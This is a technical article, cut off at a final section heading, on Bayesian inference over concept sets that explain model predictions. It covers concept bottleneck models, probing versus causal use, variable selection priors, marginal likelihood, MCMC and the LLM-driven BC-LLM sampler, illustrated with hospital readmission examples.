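# Bayesian uncertainty about which concepts explain a model's behaviour

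## Concepts, explanations and Bayes' rule

Interpretability research studies how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. One branch of it, concept-based explanation, explains a model's behaviour through properties that a person can name and check, such as a mention of smoking in a clinical note or a bone spur in a knee X-ray. Several such explanations often fit the same behaviour about equally well. Most current methods choose one of them, whereas Bayesian inference gives each a probability and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in.

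### Concepts as functions

A concept is a property together with a rule that gives it a value on any input. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function of the model's input whose values are either binary or real numbers. For example, a concept for a hospital's patient notes could be "does the note mention smoking?" Its function $\phi(x)$ returns 1 if the note $x$ records twenty years of cigarettes and 0 if it never mentions tobacco.

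The wording of the question matters. A note that reads "never smoked" literally mentions smoking, so a hospital interested in the habit rather than the word needs a more precise question. In a test on real hospital notes, Feng and colleagues ask whether the note mentions the patient smoking in the present or the past. Whether the patient has quit is a different question and so a different concept. Substance use is also a different, broader concept, even though its answers will often match those about smoking.

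A person can read the notes and compute these values, but a large language model can do it much more cheaply. An explanation usually needs more than one concept. A candidate explanation's concept set is the small group of concepts it uses to explain the model's behaviour, for example smoking, alcohol and unemployment.

### Which concepts predict, and which concepts a network uses

"Which concepts matter for readmission?" can be a question about patients or a question about a network, and people often run the two together.

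The hospital has its patients' notes, knows who came back within a month, and wants to know which properties of the notes predict a return. One tool for this is a concept bottleneck model, which first computes the values of named concepts and then predicts from those values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input into concept values and $f$ turns those values into a prediction. They trained such models on inputs labelled with their true concept values and outcomes. In one task the inputs were 36,369 knee X-rays, the concepts were ten findings that radiologists had graded, and the outcome was the severity of arthritis. The restriction did little harm to accuracy. The best bottleneck models predicted severity slightly better than an unrestricted network did, and on photographs of 200 bird species the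 best one misclassified 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the unrestricted network.

Feng and colleagues mostly take $f$ to be a logistic regression on $K$ concepts:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta_0 + \theta_1\phi_1(x) + \dots + \theta_K\phi_K(x)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and each coefficient $\theta_k$ sets how strongly and in which direction its concept moves the prediction. The data are the notes and the recorded outcomes.

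The concept values explain the model's predictions because $f$ receives nothing else, but they can carry information that the concepts' names don't convey. If the concept is a grey breast, for example, $g$ may output 0.2 for a blue one. Researchers call this problem leakage. A good fit also doesn't mean that the concepts cause the outcome. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling could predict arthritis very well without causing it.

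Now suppose that the hospital already runs a neural network trained directly on the text without named concepts, and wants to know what drives its predictions. An explanation fitted afterwards to such a network is called a post-hoc explanation. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) say that it requires a set of candidate concepts and a collection of example inputs, called the probe dataset, in addition to the network. Their method estimates how strongly each concept is present in each input, then fits a linear equation that reproduces the network's logits, the raw scores behind its predictions. The data for this calculation are the network's outputs, not the patients' outcomes.

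The two answers can therefore disagree and both be right. Smoking may predict readmission even if the network's output does not depend on it. The network may instead depend on something medically irrelevant, such as the template one clinic uses for its notes, and a good post-hoc explanation has to show that fault rather than correct it. A new bottleneck model that the hospital trains on patient outcomes would not reveal the network's fault.

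### Encoded in a network, or used by it

Unlike a patient, a trained network also provides data in the form of activations, the numbers its internal layers compute while producing an output. Probing is a common technique that trains a small, separate classifier to predict a property from these numbers. If the classifier can predict whether a note mentions smoking, the network encodes smoking. But the network uses that information only if changing the encoded value would change the output.

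Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a concept that doesn't help a model with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help. They then probed the networks for tense. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on an equally large sample with mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training. In a further run on the full training set, starting with random vectors reduced the probe's accuracy for the same design to about 61%.

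*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) uses coloured shapes to illustrate how a network can encode a property that its output does not depend on. A network's last layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. Two of those numbers can encode two properties at once, for example colour in their sum and shape in their difference. A last layer that adds them predicts colour without using shape, but a probe with its own weights can still recover shape. Other researchers had recovered patients' race from the internal layers of networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. Glocker and colleagues argue that this alone does not establish that race affects the diagnosis.

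Researchers test whether a model uses information in its activations by deleting or altering part of them and observing the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe that reads truthfulness from the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's True/False answer. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Deleting shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image networks that count objects, where some middle-layer activations change the prediction although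 probes recover little about the count from them.

The result of an intervention can still have more than one explanation. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) erased age and sex from the features that medical-image networks compute, then retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained. Accuracy fell in all twelve combinations of network and diagnostic task. The classifier may have used age as a stand-in for disease, or ageing and disease may change the image in similar ways, so that erasing one erases part of the other. Sharma then paired each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex, so that these traits no longer predicted the diagnosis. Erasure then caused no detectable loss of accuracy, which favours the first explanation.

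### Bayes' rule for explanations

Bayes' rule works for both questions, with different data. For each candidate explanation it takes two ingredients. The prior is the probability that the analyst gives the explanation before looking at the data; it might favour short concept sets, or concepts that medical knowledge makes plausible. The likelihood is the probability that the explanation gives to the data that the analyst then observes. Multiply the two, divide by the total over all candidates, and the result is the posterior, the probability of the explanation after the data:

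$$P(e \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid e)\,P(e)}{\sum_{e'} P(D \mid e')\,P(e')}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the field's statistical weaknesses, proposes applying Bayes' rule to explanations of networks, where $D$ is a record of activations and outputs, some recorded under intervention. For Feng and colleagues, the explanation $e$ is a concept set and $D$ consists of outcomes. A concept set does not specify its coefficients, so its likelihood is an average over their possible values, called the marginal likelihood.

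Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two explanations. Under the first, the chance of readmission is 30% if the note mentions smoking and 10% if it does not. Under the second, the chances are the same but depend on whether the note mentions alcohol. The analyst starts at 50% for each explanation. The first patient's note mentions smoking but not alcohol, and the patient is readmitted. This outcome had a probability of 0.3 under the smoking explanation and 0.1 under the alcohol explanation, so the probability of the smoking explanation rises to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. A second patient with the same kind of note is not readmitted. The likelihoods are now 0.7 and 0.9, so the probability of the smoking explanation falls to 70%.

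The sum in the denominator covers only the candidates on the analyst's list, so their posteriors add up to 100% even if the true explanation is not among them. When there are thousands of possible concepts, or an unlimited number, the sum is too long to write out, so practical methods draw samples from the posterior instead.

### Correlated concepts

Both of those patients had unusual notes. Doctors who record smoking tend to record drinking too, so the two concepts are correlated, and knowing the value of one changes the odds of the other. Here are 100 invented notes.

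| | Mentions alcohol | Does not mention alcohol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mentions smoking** | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| **Does not mention smoking** | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Alcohol appears in 90% of the notes that mention smoking and 7% of those that don't. The two concepts have the same value on 92 of the 100 notes, so on those notes the two explanations give the patient the same chance of readmission and Bayes' rule leaves the posterior unchanged. All the evidence for telling the explanations apart comes from the other eight notes. Without such notes, the explanations would be observationally equivalent, and collecting more notes of the same kind would not help.

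Two concepts can be correlated without either causing the other. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) gives an example from portraits in which three in four people with earrings wear a necklace, but only one in four people without earrings do. Dressing up explains both, so among people who have dressed up, the share with a necklace is the same whether or not they wear earrings. Similarly, a doctor who asks every patient about every habit would create correlations between the habits recorded in clinical notes.

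### Three kinds of uncertainty

When a model predicts a 30% chance that a patient will be readmitted, the uncertainty is about the outcome and will end when we learn whether the patient was readmitted.

Uncertainty about whether a concept is present concerns a single input. A note may say only "tobacco: see earlier record", or a photograph may cut off the bird's tail. In *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) represent this uncertainty by giving each concept in an image a probability distribution, which is wider where the image is ambiguous. The model derives its uncertainty about the bird's species from these distributions. Stochastic concept bottleneck models also represent uncertainty about concepts, but treat the concepts in an input jointly. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) describes them as placing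 a multivariate normal distribution over the concept scores, so that when a user corrects one concept, the correlated ones shift as well. Hoffmann and colleagues add this distribution to a finished bottleneck model by training one small extra module.

Both designs take the list of concepts as given. A posterior over explanations expresses uncertainty about the list itself, that is, about which concepts explain the behaviour. This uncertainty can be large even when the other kinds are small. A careful reader could mark smoking and alcohol in all 100 notes with certainty, and the two explanations would still produce identical forecasts for 92 of the patients. The hospital could not find out which explanation is right by reading any single note more carefully.

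### One explanation where several fit

Standard training produces one bottleneck model with one set of coefficients, which Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the "unique truth" paradigm in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained ten such models together on the same animal photographs, each within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's accuracy. To recognise a beaver, one model relied mostly on the absence of features such as stripes and flying, while another relied on chewing teeth and small size. Together, the models' lists of their ten most important concepts contained 59 different concepts. The training procedure deliberately made the models differ, so that number reflects what the data permit more than what ordinary training produces. But models that differed only in their random starting values, and met the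 same standard of accuracy, still used 43 different concepts by the same count.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a group of equally good models. Piratla and colleagues found that even for a single network, post-hoc explanations vary with the probe dataset and the list of available concepts. Some of that variation is noise, which more data would reduce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this noise from the harder case in which incompatible explanations fit the network equally well, which better estimates of the noise cannot resolve. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, for example as a posterior distribution. A method that returns only its best-scoring explanation doesn't show whether the runner-up fits far worse or equally well.

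## The posterior distribution over sets of concepts

We compare the best explanation with the second best by taking the ratio of their posterior probabilities. When each explanation contains a single concept, we can calculate this ratio in a few lines of arithmetic.

### Two concepts and ten notes

A hospital has ten notes and wants to know whether smoking or alcohol predicts readmission. It initially considers the two explanations equally likely. Under each explanation, the chance of readmission is 0.9 if the note mentions that concept and 0.1 if it doesn't.

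The two concepts have the same value on six of the notes, so those notes don't affect the odds between the two explanations. In the other four, three patients had the outcome that smoking predicts and one had the outcome that alcohol predicts. These four outcomes have probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 under the smoking explanation and 0.1³ × 0.9 = 0.0009 under the alcohol explanation. The odds are therefore 81 to 1 in favour of smoking, which gives the smoking explanation a posterior probability of 81/82, or 0.988.

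A net difference of two patients gives this much confidence only because the assumed relationship is strong. If the chances were 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the same ten notes would give odds of only 5.4 to 1 and a probability of 0.84.

In practice the hospital doesn't know these chances. It can treat the strength as unknown and average over it. Let $q$ be the chance that an outcome matches the concept, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand, and suppose that on the six shared notes the outcome matches both concepts five times. Smoking then matches eight outcomes of ten and alcohol six. The average probability of the data under smoking is

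$$\int_0^1 q^8(1-q)^2\,dq = \frac{1}{495}$$

and the same integral for alcohol, with exponents 6 and 4, is 1/2310. The odds fall to 4.7 to 1 and the probability to 0.82. The six shared notes no longer cancel, because they help to show how strong the relationship is and so how much a mismatch should count. If all six had matched, the odds would be 12 to 1.

### Bayesian variable selection

Bayesian variable selection is a general version of this calculation, which statisticians developed for choosing the inputs of a regression. It starts from a finite list of $p$ candidate concepts. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner (2018), in *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, give each candidate an indicator that is 1 if the concept belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. Concepts outside the set have coefficients at or very near zero (the "spike"), while those inside it have coefficients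 drawn from a much wider distribution, commonly a normal one centred on zero (the "slab").

The indicators need their own prior, and one that looks harmless can make small sets extremely improbable. If each of 100 concepts has an independent 50% chance of belonging to the set, the expected size is 50, and the prior probability of a set with ten concepts or fewer is below one in ten quadrillion. Narisetty and He (2014), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Shrinking and Diffusing Priors*, note that any fixed chance of inclusion pushes the prior probability of small sets towards zero as the number of candidates, $p$, grows. They use a chance proportional to $1/p$. *MCMC algorithms for Bayesian variable selection in the logistic regression model* (2014) sets it to the expected number of relevant variables divided by $p$, which is 5% if five of 100 concepts are expected to be relevant.

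Another option is to give the chance of inclusion a beta distribution, as *Bayesian Variable Selection with the Quasi-Posterior* (2026) does. In the simplest case, where every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, all set sizes have the same total probability, and sets of the same size are equally probable. With 100 candidates there are 100 one-concept sets and 4,950 two-concept sets, so each pair starts out about 50 times less probable than each single concept.

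Given a concept set $c$, the logistic regression described earlier turns concept values and coefficients $\theta$ into a probability for each outcome. The marginal likelihood averages over the prior for the coefficients, just as the hospital averaged over $q$:

$$p(y \mid c, X) = \int p(y \mid \theta, c, X)\; p(\theta \mid c)\; d\theta$$

Here $X$ stands for the notes and $y$ for their outcomes. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over sets:

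$$p(c \mid y, X) \propto p(y \mid c, X)\; p(c)$$

A posterior over thousands of sets is hard to read, so analysts usually summarise it one concept at a time. The inclusion probability of concept $j$ is the total posterior probability of the sets that contain it:

$$P(j \in c \mid y, X) = \sum_{c\,:\,j \in c} p(c \mid y, X)$$

The concepts' inclusion probabilities add up to the expected size of the set, not to 1. They also don't show which concepts occur together. Suppose that three pairs, smoking with alcohol, smoking with unemployment, and alcohol with unemployment, each have a posterior probability of one third. Every concept then has an inclusion probability of two thirds. A common rule selects all concepts with an inclusion probability above 0.5. Here it would select all three, a set with a posterior probability of zero. Narisetty and He use the rule because finding the most probable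 set is hard when there are many variables. They note that the rule may not select the most probable set, but under their conditions the probability that it does approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

When data are limited, inclusion probabilities can fail to distinguish weak concepts from irrelevant ones. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner generated 100 artificial data sets, each with 40 observations and nine independent variables, of which three had strong effects, three had effects a tenth as large and three had none. The estimated inclusion probabilities of the strong variables rounded to 1 in every data set. The probability for a weak variable exceeded 0.5 in only 23 to 38 of the data sets, depending on the variable and the prior, and the probability for a variable with no effect did so in 8 to 26. They used linear regression with numerical outcomes, but weak concepts should be at least as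 hard to detect in readmission data, since a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a measurement.

### Why averaging penalises needless concepts

Adding a concept to a set can't worsen the best available fit, because the new coefficient can always be zero. A method that compared only best fits would therefore never rank the smaller set higher. The marginal likelihood can be higher for the smaller set, and a small example shows why.

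Suppose 10 of 20 patients were readmitted. The notes for 10 of the patients mention a pet. Five of those patients were readmitted, and so were 5 of the other 10. One explanation uses no concepts and has a single unknown readmission rate. Another uses the pet concept and has two unknown rates, one for patients whose notes mention a pet and one for the rest. Each rate has a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Both explanations fit the data best when their rates are 0.5, and at those rates they give the data the same probability.

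The average probability of the data, or marginal likelihood, is about 1 in 3.9 million with one rate and about 1 in 7.7 million with two, so the needless concept halves it. This happens because the two-rate explanation spreads its prior over every combination of rates, such as 80% for pet owners and 30% for everyone else, and most of these fit badly. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the needless concept lowers the marginal likelihood by a factor of 5.7 instead of 2.

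If 8 of the 10 pet owners and 2 of the 10 others had been readmitted, the improvement in fit would outweigh the penalty for including the concept. The odds would be nearly 16 to 1 in favour of including it.

*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) gives the general form of the marginal likelihood as $Z = \ell_{\max} W$, where $\ell_{\max}$ is the likelihood at the best-fitting coefficients and $W$ is the Occam factor. The Occam factor is at most 1, and it is small when only a small part of the prior fits the data well. The physicist Stephen Gull named the factor in 1988, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) traces how David MacKay developed the idea. For one extra coefficient, the factor is roughly the width of the range of values that fit well divided by the width of the range that the prior allows. The first width shrinks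 in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ observations, so the penalty grows with the amount of data. According to *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026), an extra parameter has to improve the fit by at least the factor by which it reduces $W$.

This penalty is separate from any preference for small sets in the prior over sets, and the two multiply. The penalty also depends on the prior for the coefficients. An analyst who doubles the width of that prior to be more open-minded roughly doubles the penalty for each additional concept. A higher marginal likelihood also doesn't guarantee better predictions on new data. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) gives examples in which the model with the higher marginal likelihood generalises worse.

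Feng and colleagues fix the number of concepts, $K$, in advance. Every set in their posterior therefore has the same number of coefficients, so the penalty on size cannot favour one set over another. If $K$ is four and only three concepts matter, every set must include at least one unnecessary concept.

### Sampling instead of summing

Thirty candidate concepts give more than a billion possible sets. Even if the analyst allows only sets of four, 1,000 candidates give 41 billion. Each set also requires its own integral over the coefficients. That integral has an exact formula in linear regression with suitable priors, but not in logistic regression.

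The usual remedy for the integral is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true curve over the coefficients with a bell curve of the same height and curvature at the peak. *Adaptive MCMC for Bayesian variable selection in generalised linear models* (2023) gives the result, here for a set with $d$ coefficients:

$$p(y \mid c, X) \approx p(y \mid \hat\theta, c, X)\; p(\hat\theta \mid c)\; (2\pi)^{d/2}\, |H|^{-1/2}$$

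Here $\hat\theta$ is the peak, and $H$ measures how sharply the curve falls away from it. The first term is the fit at the peak, and the other terms together act as the Occam factor. The approximation improves as data accumulate. With few observations it is biased, so a sampler that relies on it targets a somewhat different distribution from the true posterior.

To avoid summing over all the sets, analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk from set to set that spends time on each in proportion to its posterior probability. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm builds such a walk from two operations. It draws a candidate $c'$ from a proposal distribution $Q$, then moves there from the current set $c$ with probability

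$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(c' \mid y, X)\; Q(c \mid c')}{p(c \mid y, X)\; Q(c' \mid c)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. The huge sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule appears in both posteriors and cancels.

Suppose set A has a posterior probability of 0.6 and set B of 0.2, and the algorithm is as likely to propose B from A as A from B. It accepts every move from B to A and a third of the moves from A to B. Moves in the two directions are then equally frequent, since 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.2 × 1, and the walk spends three times as long at A as at B. The $Q$ terms correct for proposals that favour some sets over others. Once the walk has converged, the inclusion probability of a concept is approximately the share of visited sets that contain it.

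Such walks can still take very long when the space of sets is large. For linear regression, Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026) avoid them in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* by fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior, in which each variable is included independently with its own probability. They prove that under suitable conditions these probabilities converge to the exact inclusion probabilities. But because the variables are independent, this distribution can't represent that a set contains smoking or alcohol but rarely both.

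### BC-LLM

All of this assumes a list of concepts. No complete list exists for hospital notes, because every question can be refined endlessly, and labelling thousands of notes for thousands of questions would be expensive even with a language model. Feng and colleagues therefore let the list grow during sampling. Their algorithm, BC-LLM, keeps a current set of $K$ concepts and repeatedly tries to replace one of them with a candidate suggested by a language model.

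First, the language model reads each note once and extracts keyphrases, short descriptions such as "diabetes" that are not yet precise questions. A regression finds the keyphrases that best predict the outcome, and the language model turns them into $K$ initial concepts. The algorithm then goes through the $K$ positions in turn and does the following at each one.

1. It drops the concept $c_k$ in that position, keeps the others, $c_{-k}$, and randomly selects half of the notes, $S$.
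2. It fits a regression on those notes with the remaining concepts and all the keyphrases as inputs. The most predictive keyphrases show what the remaining concepts fail to explain.
3. The language model receives this list of keyphrases and proposes yes-or-no questions, each with a probability. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", for example, it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" with a probability of 0.4.
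4. The language model answers the new questions for every note with 1 or 0, or with a probability where the note is unclear.
5. The other half of the notes, $S^c$, determines whether a new concept replaces the old one.

The keyphrase list is needed because a language model can't usefully review hundreds of full notes in one prompt. The example prompt also forbids questions that join two concepts with "or", questions whose answer is almost always yes, and questions likely to agree with an existing concept on more than 95% of notes.

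In the version with a single candidate $c'$, the probability of acceptance is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S,\, c_{-k},\, c',\, X)}{p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S,\, c_{-k},\, c_k,\, X)}\right\}$$

The numerator is the probability of the second half's outcomes under the new set, averaged over the posterior of its coefficients given the first half, $y_S$. The marginal likelihood averages over their prior instead. The denominator is the same quantity for the old set. The algorithm always accepts the new concept if it predicts the second half better, and sometimes accepts it if it predicts worse. For example, a candidate that lowers the log-likelihood by 2 has a 14% chance of acceptance ($e^{-2}$).

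The ratio contains neither a prior nor a proposal distribution, although the general Metropolis–Hastings formula has both. They cancel under one assumption. Whichever concept $c$ fills position $k$, the posterior of the full set is proportional to

$$p(c \mid c_{-k}, y_S, X)\; \times\; p(y_{S^c} \mid y_S, c_{-k}, c, X)$$

The first factor, which Feng and colleagues call the partial posterior, is the probability of the concept given the first half of the outcomes. If the language model proposes concepts with exactly these probabilities, this factor equals $Q$ and cancels in the acceptance formula, leaving the ratio for the second half.

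In practice BC-LLM draws a batch of $M$ candidates, which allows the language model to answer all the new questions about a note in one query. Each candidate $m$ gets a weight $w_m$, its likelihood on the second half multiplied by the probability $Q_m$ that the language model stated for it. The current concept gets a weight $w_0$ in the same way. The algorithm picks one candidate, $j$, with a chance proportional to its weight and accepts it with probability

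$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{Q_0 \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m}{Q_j \sum_{m \neq j} w_m}\right\}$$

where the sum in the denominator includes the current concept, $m = 0$. With $M = 1$ this becomes the simpler ratio above. With more candidates, the stated probabilities enter the calculation directly, so errors in them can affect the result.

### How much data the language model should receive

Showing the language model half the data is a compromise between two simpler designs. In one, the language model receives no data and proposes concepts from general knowledge, such as why patients return to hospital. The acceptance ratio then compares marginal likelihoods on the full data. This gives valid samples if the proposals follow the prior, but most candidates will be irrelevant, and the algorithm will reject them only after labelling every note.

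*Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* (Wang, 2020) proves that when a Metropolis–Hastings sampler's proposals ignore the current state, the distance between the walk and its target shrinks at a rate of $1 - 1/w^*$ per step, where $w^*$ is the largest ratio of target probability to proposal probability. For one position with the other concepts held fixed, the target is the posterior and the proposal is the prior. If the right concept has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and a posterior probability of 0.9, then $w^*$ is 900. A walk that starts at a wrong concept then needs about 2,600 proposals before its chance of being at the right one is within 5 percentage points of 0.9. Sampling is slower when the data more strongly support a concept to which the language model gave a low prior probability. By comparison, BC-LLM considers about 200 candidates in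 total when it looks for four concepts.

At the other extreme, the language model receives all the data and proposes concepts according to its own estimate of their posterior. The acceptance ratio is then always 1, because no outcomes remain to correct that estimate. This would be ideal if the estimate were exactly right, since every proposal would already be a correct sample. But the algorithm accepts every proposal even when the estimate is wrong, including bad concepts.

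How much this matters depends on how well language models follow Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian forecaster must have. If a forecaster extends a data series with its own predictions, its later forecasts should on average equal its current one. Language models passed this test on short series, but their forecasts drifted on longer ones. Feng and colleagues cite this result as a reason not to rely on a language model's own inference from large samples.

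Newer models do better. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had language models identify fictional classes of protein from the results of successive experiments, and compared the models' stated probabilities with the correct posterior. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly. With reasoning and the ability to run code, they improved drastically and could closely approximate even posteriors that have no exact formula. This weakens the case against the all-data design but does not remove it, because Filbry and colleagues gave the models a fixed prior and a finite list of classes. BC-LLM has no such list, and its prior exists only implicitly in what the language model tends to propose.

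In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) apply a similar idea to complete rules in plain language, such as "the label is 1 if the sum of the digits is even", so the posterior ranges over the form of the model as well as its inputs. A language model revises a rule after receiving a batch of examples, and the algorithm accepts or rejects the revision according to its likelihood on the same batch. Using the same examples to propose and test a revision favours rules that happen to suit that batch. Zhang and colleagues also leave the prior and the proposal probabilities out of the acceptance ratio, because they have no way to compute them for a whole text, and acknowledge that the result is only close to a true posterior. Even so, accuracy on the digit-sum task was 22 percentage points higher with this check than when the algorithm accepted every revision.

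### Settings, and what the proof assumes

Feng and colleagues recommend using half the notes for proposals. A smaller share makes the candidates more varied but less relevant, while a larger share makes them more alike, and they may not generalise. They use ten candidates per step, because the first few suggestions tend to be the best and because a language model can reliably answer only a limited number of questions at once. Their experiments run for five rounds, each visiting every position once. The first round is greedy, taking the best-scoring candidate instead of drawing one at random. The last 20 concept sets serve as the sample from the posterior.

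These numbers are very small for Markov chain Monte Carlo, where thousands of samples are normal. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner, for example, kept 5,000 for each of their data sets. The numbers are small here because sampling requires so many labelling queries, about 20,000 for five rounds with four concepts and 1,000 notes. With 20 samples, an inclusion probability can only be a multiple of 5%. Consecutive sets also differ in at most one concept, so the samples contain less information than 20 independent ones would. Feng and colleagues consider five rounds enough for accurate predictions but suggest about ten for measuring uncertainty about the concepts.

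They prove that the posterior over concept sets is a stationary distribution of the algorithm. This means that if the current set is a random draw from the posterior, the set after the next update will be too. The proof does not establish how many rounds the algorithm needs to reach the posterior from its starting point.

It also assumes that the language model proposes every concept with exactly its partial posterior probability, for every random half of the notes and every combination of remaining concepts, and that all these probabilities derive from one prior. A language model would break this assumption if it considered smoking a likely cause of readmission in one prompt and an unlikely one in the next, given the same evidence, or if it gave too much weight to the top of the keyphrase list. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could not meet the assumption exactly, because the prompt contains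 a summary of the first half rather than the outcomes themselves. Feng and colleagues say that the assumption holds at best approximately. Their second theorem does not require it, but applies only in the limit of infinite data.

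## How the posterior narrows as data accumulate

Each observation multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities that they gave to the outcome. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. If explanations $A$ and $B$ start out equally probable, then after $n$ notes

$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

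The average size of one term determines how fast the posterior narrows.

### The average evidence in one note

Suppose that $A$ is true. For a particular note it gives a chance of readmission $p$, while $B$ gives $q$. With probability $p$ the patient returns, which adds $\ln(p/q)$ to the log odds. Otherwise the note adds $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. The average is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

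This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Over $n$ randomly chosen notes, the expected log odds are

$$n \times \text{the average of } \mathrm{KL}(p(x) \,\|\, q(x)) \text{ over notes } x$$

Only notes on which the explanations make different predictions narrow the posterior. *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2020) gives the general result that the likelihood of a wrong hypothesis, relative to that of the true distribution, falls exponentially at a rate equal to the divergence between the two.

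In the example with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose that smoking is the true explanation. Each note on which smoking and alcohol differ adds $\ln 9$, or 2.20 nats, to the log odds for smoking if the outcome matches smoking, which happens nine times in ten, and subtracts the same amount otherwise. The average gain is 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to 4.60 nats, so the expected log odds reach that level after about 2.6 such notes. The total number of notes the hospital needs therefore depends mainly on how often the two concepts differ.

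| Share of notes on which the concepts disagree | Notes needed if the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 | Notes needed if the chances are 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 68 |
| 2% | 131 | 678 |
| 0.1% | 2,614 | 13,558 |

Realistic medical effects are even weaker. In the earlier table, 8 of the 100 notes had smoking or alcohol but not both. If the chance of readmission is 30% with the true concept and 10% without it, the hospital needs about 425 notes with a similar mix to tell the two concepts apart.

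The evidence needed grows slowly with the number of candidate concepts. For one concept to reach 99% against 999 rivals that fit equally poorly, its odds against each must be about 99,000 to 1, or 11.5 nats. That takes 6.5 disagreements with each rival, compared with 2.6 when there is only one rival. The true figure is somewhat higher, because among so many rivals a few will fit well by luck.

An analyst who can choose the inputs needs far fewer of them. If the two concepts disagree on 2% of notes, about 128 of 131 random notes can't help distinguish them, and the analyst can skip these by searching for notes that mention only one of the concepts. This doesn't bias the comparison as long as the choice depends on the notes and not on the outcomes. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar automated system for finding scientific equations. The system computes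 a probability for each candidate equation, selects the next experiment for the information it should provide, and uses a language model to propose new equations that fit what the current ones fail to explain.

A method also has to score its candidates on all the data for the posterior to narrow at this rate. One of the two algorithms that Zhang and colleagues use for rules in plain language weights each rule by its likelihood on only the 40 most recent examples. That was enough for the digit-sum task, where a rule unrelated to the right one is wrong about half the time. The weighted rules reached 100% accuracy in every run, whereas an unweighted vote among five independently trained rules averaged 67.2% because the wrong rules outvoted the right ones. But two rules that differ on 2% of inputs would disagree on fewer than one of the 40 examples on average.

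### How far single datasets scatter

The figures in the table are averages, and single datasets vary widely around them. Suppose that many hospitals each collect 131 notes, the concepts disagree on 2% of notes, and the chances are 0.9 and 0.1. About 7% of the hospitals will find no disagreement and remain at 50%. In about 15% (including those 7%) the data will not favour smoking, and in 3% they will favour alcohol. Only 37% will reach odds of 99 to 1. The odds are always a power of 9, so a lead of two patients gives 81 to 1, which is just short. For a 95% chance of reaching 99 to 1, a hospital needs about 450 notes, more than three times the figure in the table.

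Strongly misleading data are rare, however. If smoking is the true explanation and the two explanations start out equally probable, the chance that the data will give odds of at least 99 to 1 for alcohol is at most 1 in 99 at any planned sample size.

### Missing concepts and needless ones

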